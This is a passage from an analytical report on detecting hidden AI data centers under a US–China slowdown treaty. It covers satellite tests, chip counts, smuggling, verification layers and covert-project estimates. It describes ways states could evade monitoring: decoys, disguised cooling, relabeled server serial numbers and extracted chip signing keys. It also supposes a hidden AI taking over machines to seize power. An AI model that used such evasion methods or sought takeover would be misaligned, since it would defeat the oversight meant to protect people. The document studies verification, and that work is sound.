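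Multiplying the odds gives the same result. Before any test, the odds that a given site hides computing are about 1 to 4,000. The first test is 80 times as likely to flag a site that hides computing as one that doesn't, so a flag raises the odds to 1 to 50. For the second test the ratio is 16, so a second flag raises the odds to about 1 to 3.

Analysts who want to miss as few facilities as possible could run both tests on every site and investigate any that either test flags. They would catch 4.8 of the 5 on average, but would have almost 1,200 false alarms to check.

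These figures apply only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. In practice, a test based on cooling equipment and a thermal test could both wrongly flag a chemical plant with many cooling towers. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the first test's false alarms, 100 false alarms would still be on the list.

Ordinary data centers that nobody has documented make hidden ones harder to identify, because they look like data centers in every image. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI expects some to be too obscure to appear in news or databases, and thinks the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. An agreement would help, because honest owners would declare their sites and analysts could rule them out.

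### What shortens or lengthens the list

Information from another source can help more than a better image test. If a defector reported that one of the five facilities was in a particular province with 500 industrial sites, the first test would produce about five false alarms there instead of 200. Even if the tip had only a 50 percent chance of being true, a site flagged by both tests would still be more likely than not to be the hidden facility.

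Larger facilities also leave analysts fewer sites to check. If only 2,000 of the 20,000 sites have a power connection large enough for a 150 MW hall, analysts looking for one that big can ignore the other 18,000. Many more sites could power a 10 MW hall, so analysts would have to check more of them.

Decoys, by contrast, give analysts more sites to investigate. The table includes 100 decoys that pass each test as often as real facilities do. They would be expensive to run, and a government might do almost as well by making its ordinary factories harder to tell apart from data centers. If covering the factories' cooling equipment raised the first test's false alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, analysts would have five times as many innocent sites to rule out.

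| Situation | True finds after both tests | False alarms after both tests | Chance that a flagged site hides computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |
| Accurate tip about one facility among 500 sites | 0.64 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Only 2,000 sites have enough power | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| 100 convincing decoys | 3.2 | 74 | 4% |
| First test wrongly flags 5% | 3.2 | 50 | 6% |

### When the search begins

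Satellite operators keep their old images, so analysts with a suspect site can search backward for signs of construction, as the IAEA did at Fordow. The search takes little effort because it covers only one place. A builder also can't undo a mistake, because if a satellite photographed the hall before the roof went on, the image will still be in the archive ten years later.

Analysts with no suspect site could compare images of the whole country from year to year and list every industrial site that gained a building, a substation or new coolers. If 3 percent of the 20,000 sites changed over two years, they would have 600 places to examine. But the free images that cover whole countries are coarse, and sharp ones exist only for places and dates that a satellite happened to photograph. There are even fewer sharp thermal images, because the satellites that take them are so new.

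The hardest facility to detect is a data hall that a state fits out inside an existing plant with spare power and cooling before monitoring begins. The outside of the plant may never have changed, so archived satellite images may show no evidence of the work. Analysts who look for changes after the agreement takes effect would find none either.

A disguise that fools the first annual search will probably fool the next four, so repeating the search helps less than it would if each result were independent. Five independent searches, each with a 20 percent chance of finding the site, would find it 67 percent of the time. The risk of a leak, however, does build up over time.

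A state has a reason to finish a hidden data center before a treaty is signed, and it might have time, because negotiations could easily last as long as construction. But rival intelligence services would get the same warning and could start collecting images before anyone signed. The state would also have to set chips aside before inspectors began counting them.

### The bound from counting chips

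A hidden facility can't hold more chips than are missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder could also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

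Their unit seems to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies the same total of 20 million.

The 20.2 million figure comes from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The step from 4.5 million to one million is Koopmanschap and Barten's own judgment.

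Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that the count covers owners, not locations, and that a company based in one country may keep its chips in another. This is a serious gap for a treaty because the cheater would be a government, which has power over companies. Moving 100,000 H100-equivalents out of Google's data centers would take 2 percent of what Google owns. Chinese companies' chips also have known owners, but Beijing could still order some of them moved. A state could hide some of the 15.7 million chips with known owners as well as some of the remainder, so one million isn't a strict ceiling.

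Outsiders would have trouble noticing a hidden facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, or 14 times the hidden facility's capacity. Inspectors would do far better if they could compare the factory's shipping records with the chips in Google's data centers.

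Delays between sale and use also make the count less precise. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, and the buyer may be a company that assembles servers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running. If the world added a million H100-equivalents a month, a one-month delay would leave a million of them between the vendor and the owner's building.

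The total is also out of date. Epoch AI's map of data centers covers 15.1 GW and an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing. At 0.8 to 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the world would have roughly 28 to 42 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the 45 percent widens this range to between 16 and 63 million.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about 5 percent of chips were unaccounted for. If that share still held, the bound would now be 1.4 to 2.1 million chips. This is the main argument for registering chips early. Once every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored building, the hidden stock can't grow, and it shrinks as chips fail. Nobody has published a good estimate of the failure rate, but at an assumed 10 percent a year, 100,000 chips would fall to 59,000 in five years.

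Monitoring new chips is practical because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today.

Smuggling raises the limit on how large a hidden facility could be. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cites journalists at The Information who interviewed people from eight smuggling networks in 2024. Each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At about $31,000 per chip, eight $100 million deals would buy about 26,000 H100s, or fewer if the smugglers charged a premium, which is more than enough for a hidden facility of 10,000. Epoch AI leaves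 smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so its records may still list them under a legal buyer in another country.

Allen also describes how smugglers prepared for inspections by labeling other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. An inspector who only read labels would have found nothing missing.

Domestic production matters most for China, which has its own AI chip industry. If inspectors had full access to its factories, the chips would be no harder to count than TSMC's. Without that access, small omissions would add up. A factory that left 5,000 H100-equivalents a month out of its reports would supply 60,000 in a year.

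### Published views on how much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten have limited evidence that satellites can detect undisguised sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For disguised sites, they rely on judgment and conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They list active concealment among the questions they have not studied enough, and say that the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can detect using all their methods together, which can't be determined from public information.

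Scher and Thiergart don't estimate how large a hidden facility could escape detection. They prefer to track the chips, partly because distributed training lets many data centers act as one. They suggest that inspectors could count the chips in each declared hall and install cameras to check that they stay there. Later, the chips' response times to signals from servers around the world could show roughly where they are. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers from the server.

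That would show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a cave 50 kilometers away. A hidden chip can also stop responding, so inspectors would know it was missing but not where to look. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for data centers.

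MIRI is more optimistic and argues that an agreement with supply chain audits, inspections and whistleblowers would make large secret projects hard to hide. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, a range that extends well above Koopmanschap and Barten's. MIRI thinks a secret project would still probably fail, partly because the agreement would also restrict AI research. Top AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff between them, and a few hundred may be critical. If those people stopped turning up at their usual jobs, foreign intelligence services might notice.

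To avoid depending on any single method, the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely separate layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure the chips' power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It lists satellite images separately, among several less robust supplements.

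The paper claims that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. This is more plausible for declared data centers than for hidden ones. A sensor attached to a declared server makes that server harder to move, but it records nothing about an undeclared server elsewhere. Detecting a facility that was never declared depends mostly on the three layers that rely on people, and the paper calls the effectiveness of all three unclear.

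Several mediocre layers of detection can still add up to a good chance of finding a site. If whistleblowers and intelligence work each had a 40 percent chance of exposing it and satellites had a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 71 percent. As with the image tests, this holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. A remote military base with a handpicked staff might defeat all of them.

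### The numbers in AI 2040

The largest published estimates of hidden computing come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries take joint control of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them all into data centers that both can audit.

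The scenario assumes that a covert project gets about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world by the start of 2029. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a higher median estimate for a secret project, 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the optimistic end of its range, 0.1 percent of the world's computing, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, is unmonitored.

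These estimates cover a whole project, which wouldn't fit into one disguised factory. If chips in 2028 are as efficient as Epoch AI predicts for Google's Omaha site, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 260 to 330 MW including cooling, or roughly three 100 MW halls. The median project, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would need 800 to 1,000 MW, or eight to ten halls.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it rests on |
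|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, cannot be ruled out | 10,000–100,000 | Limited evidence on undisguised sites, judgment about disguise |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, upper limit | About 1 million | Epoch AI's chip count, then judgment about the remainder |
| MIRI researcher, total that escapes monitoring | 10,000–500,000 | Judgment, which he calls a guess |
| AI Futures Project, covert project in the scenario | About 500,000 | Assumption within a scenario |
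| *Additional research for Plan A*, median secret project | 1.5 million | Forecast, before detection |

The lower estimates describe a single facility and the higher ones everything a state might hide, so they disagree less than they seem to. None comes from a test in which one team hid something and another looked for it. The estimate of 10,000 chips in one facility has the best support, because they would draw 10 to 15 MW, an ordinary load for a factory. A single site with 100,000 chips is plausible only inside an existing facility that already has ample power and cooling, and the staff would still have to keep it secret.

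Some readers thought AI 2040 overstated the risk of cheating. One argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to cheat, and put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. Another replied that each side could still gain from having slightly stronger AI than its rival, even if both thought AI was dangerous. The 70 percent figure is also a guess, but the second reader's point about incentives fits the history of arms control, in which states have signed agreements and then broken them.

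### What a hidden facility could accomplish

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 20 months to complete such a run, 100,000 would take two months, and 500,000 would take 12 days. These times are optimistic. If the chips calculated at 16-bit precision and reached 40 percent of their top speed, each run would take about 2.4 times as long.

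Companies use computing for experiments, failed runs and training data as well as for the successful training run, so their total stock is a better guide to what a serious project needs than that one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had 615,000 H100-equivalents, Meta's main AI laboratory had about a million, and Google DeepMind had somewhere between 1 and 2.5 million. A hidden facility with 100,000 would have had about a sixth of SpaceXAI's computing. A project that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments, but it would then remain behind the leading companies.

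A state that already had a capable model, its own or a stolen one, could start running it on the chips immediately. Suppose the model used 100 billion parameters for each token it wrote and the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed. Each H100-equivalent would then write about 500 tokens a second. If one AI agent needed 50 tokens a second, 10,000 H100-equivalents could run about 100,000 agents at once. Their usefulness would depend on how good the model is, but they could do a considerable amount of hacking or research from a building that draws no more power than a medium-sized factory.

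The danger of a hidden project also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In the AI 2040 scenario, declared companies keep adding chips, and about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go into AI research and development. That is about 200 times the covert project's 500,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

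If a stricter agreement made declared developers stop at 10^24 FLOP, a hidden facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents could overtake them in little more than a day. The AI 2040 discussion raises this as a drawback of dismantling the chip industry altogether, because 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage in a world with abundant computing power, but might give it a real one in a world with almost none.

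One reader answered that a world without much computing would be safer in another way. Anyone who secretly built a superior AI there would have to build factories, robots and weapons before the AI could take power, and others would see this and respond. In Plan A, those machines would already exist, and a hidden AI might take them over. Which danger is greater depends on how much a very capable AI could do with few physical resources, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

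### Why the answer changes each year

A limit that is safe today becomes less safe as algorithms improve, because the same chips can produce a stronger model. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do what takes 270,000 today. Even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, the rest could do what takes almost 200,000 today.

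New chips would add to the gains from better algorithms if the state could get them. At the current rate of improvement, a 10 MW hall could hold four times as much computing power after three years. With the better algorithms as well, it could do what takes more than 1,000 MW today. Chip tracking would mainly prevent the gains from new chips. It can't stop the gains from algorithms, because a hidden laboratory can use published ones as easily as any other laboratory can.

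This is why the AI Futures Project wants progress to come from more chips rather than better methods. Critics reply that this is hard to control. In the discussion of the project's scenario, one argues that if researchers keep publishing freely, someone will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader thinks about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, so a small covert project would gain little from that progress.

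MIRI cites early research that seems to suggest the opposite. About two thirds of the recent innovations it covered came from experiments that used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But both observations could be true, because a method discovered on a few chips may help only on many thousands. Neither figure measures how much a new method helps at the size of a hidden facility, which is what matters here.

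An extreme worry is that a hidden facility could run simulated human minds. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million simulated minds, or fewer at much higher speed. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write a program that simulates a mind. If someone learned how, even a hidden facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would matter a great deal.

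Detection will improve as well, but probably less steadily. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a similar race over secret nuclear programs. In their model, AI helps the technologies that aid proliferation grow smoothly while detection advances in steps, so the range of cases in which detection is uncertain widens. This result follows from the growth rates they chose, so it doesn't show that hiders will win. But the pattern would fit data centers fairly well, since new kinds of satellite arrive every few years and better algorithms every few months.
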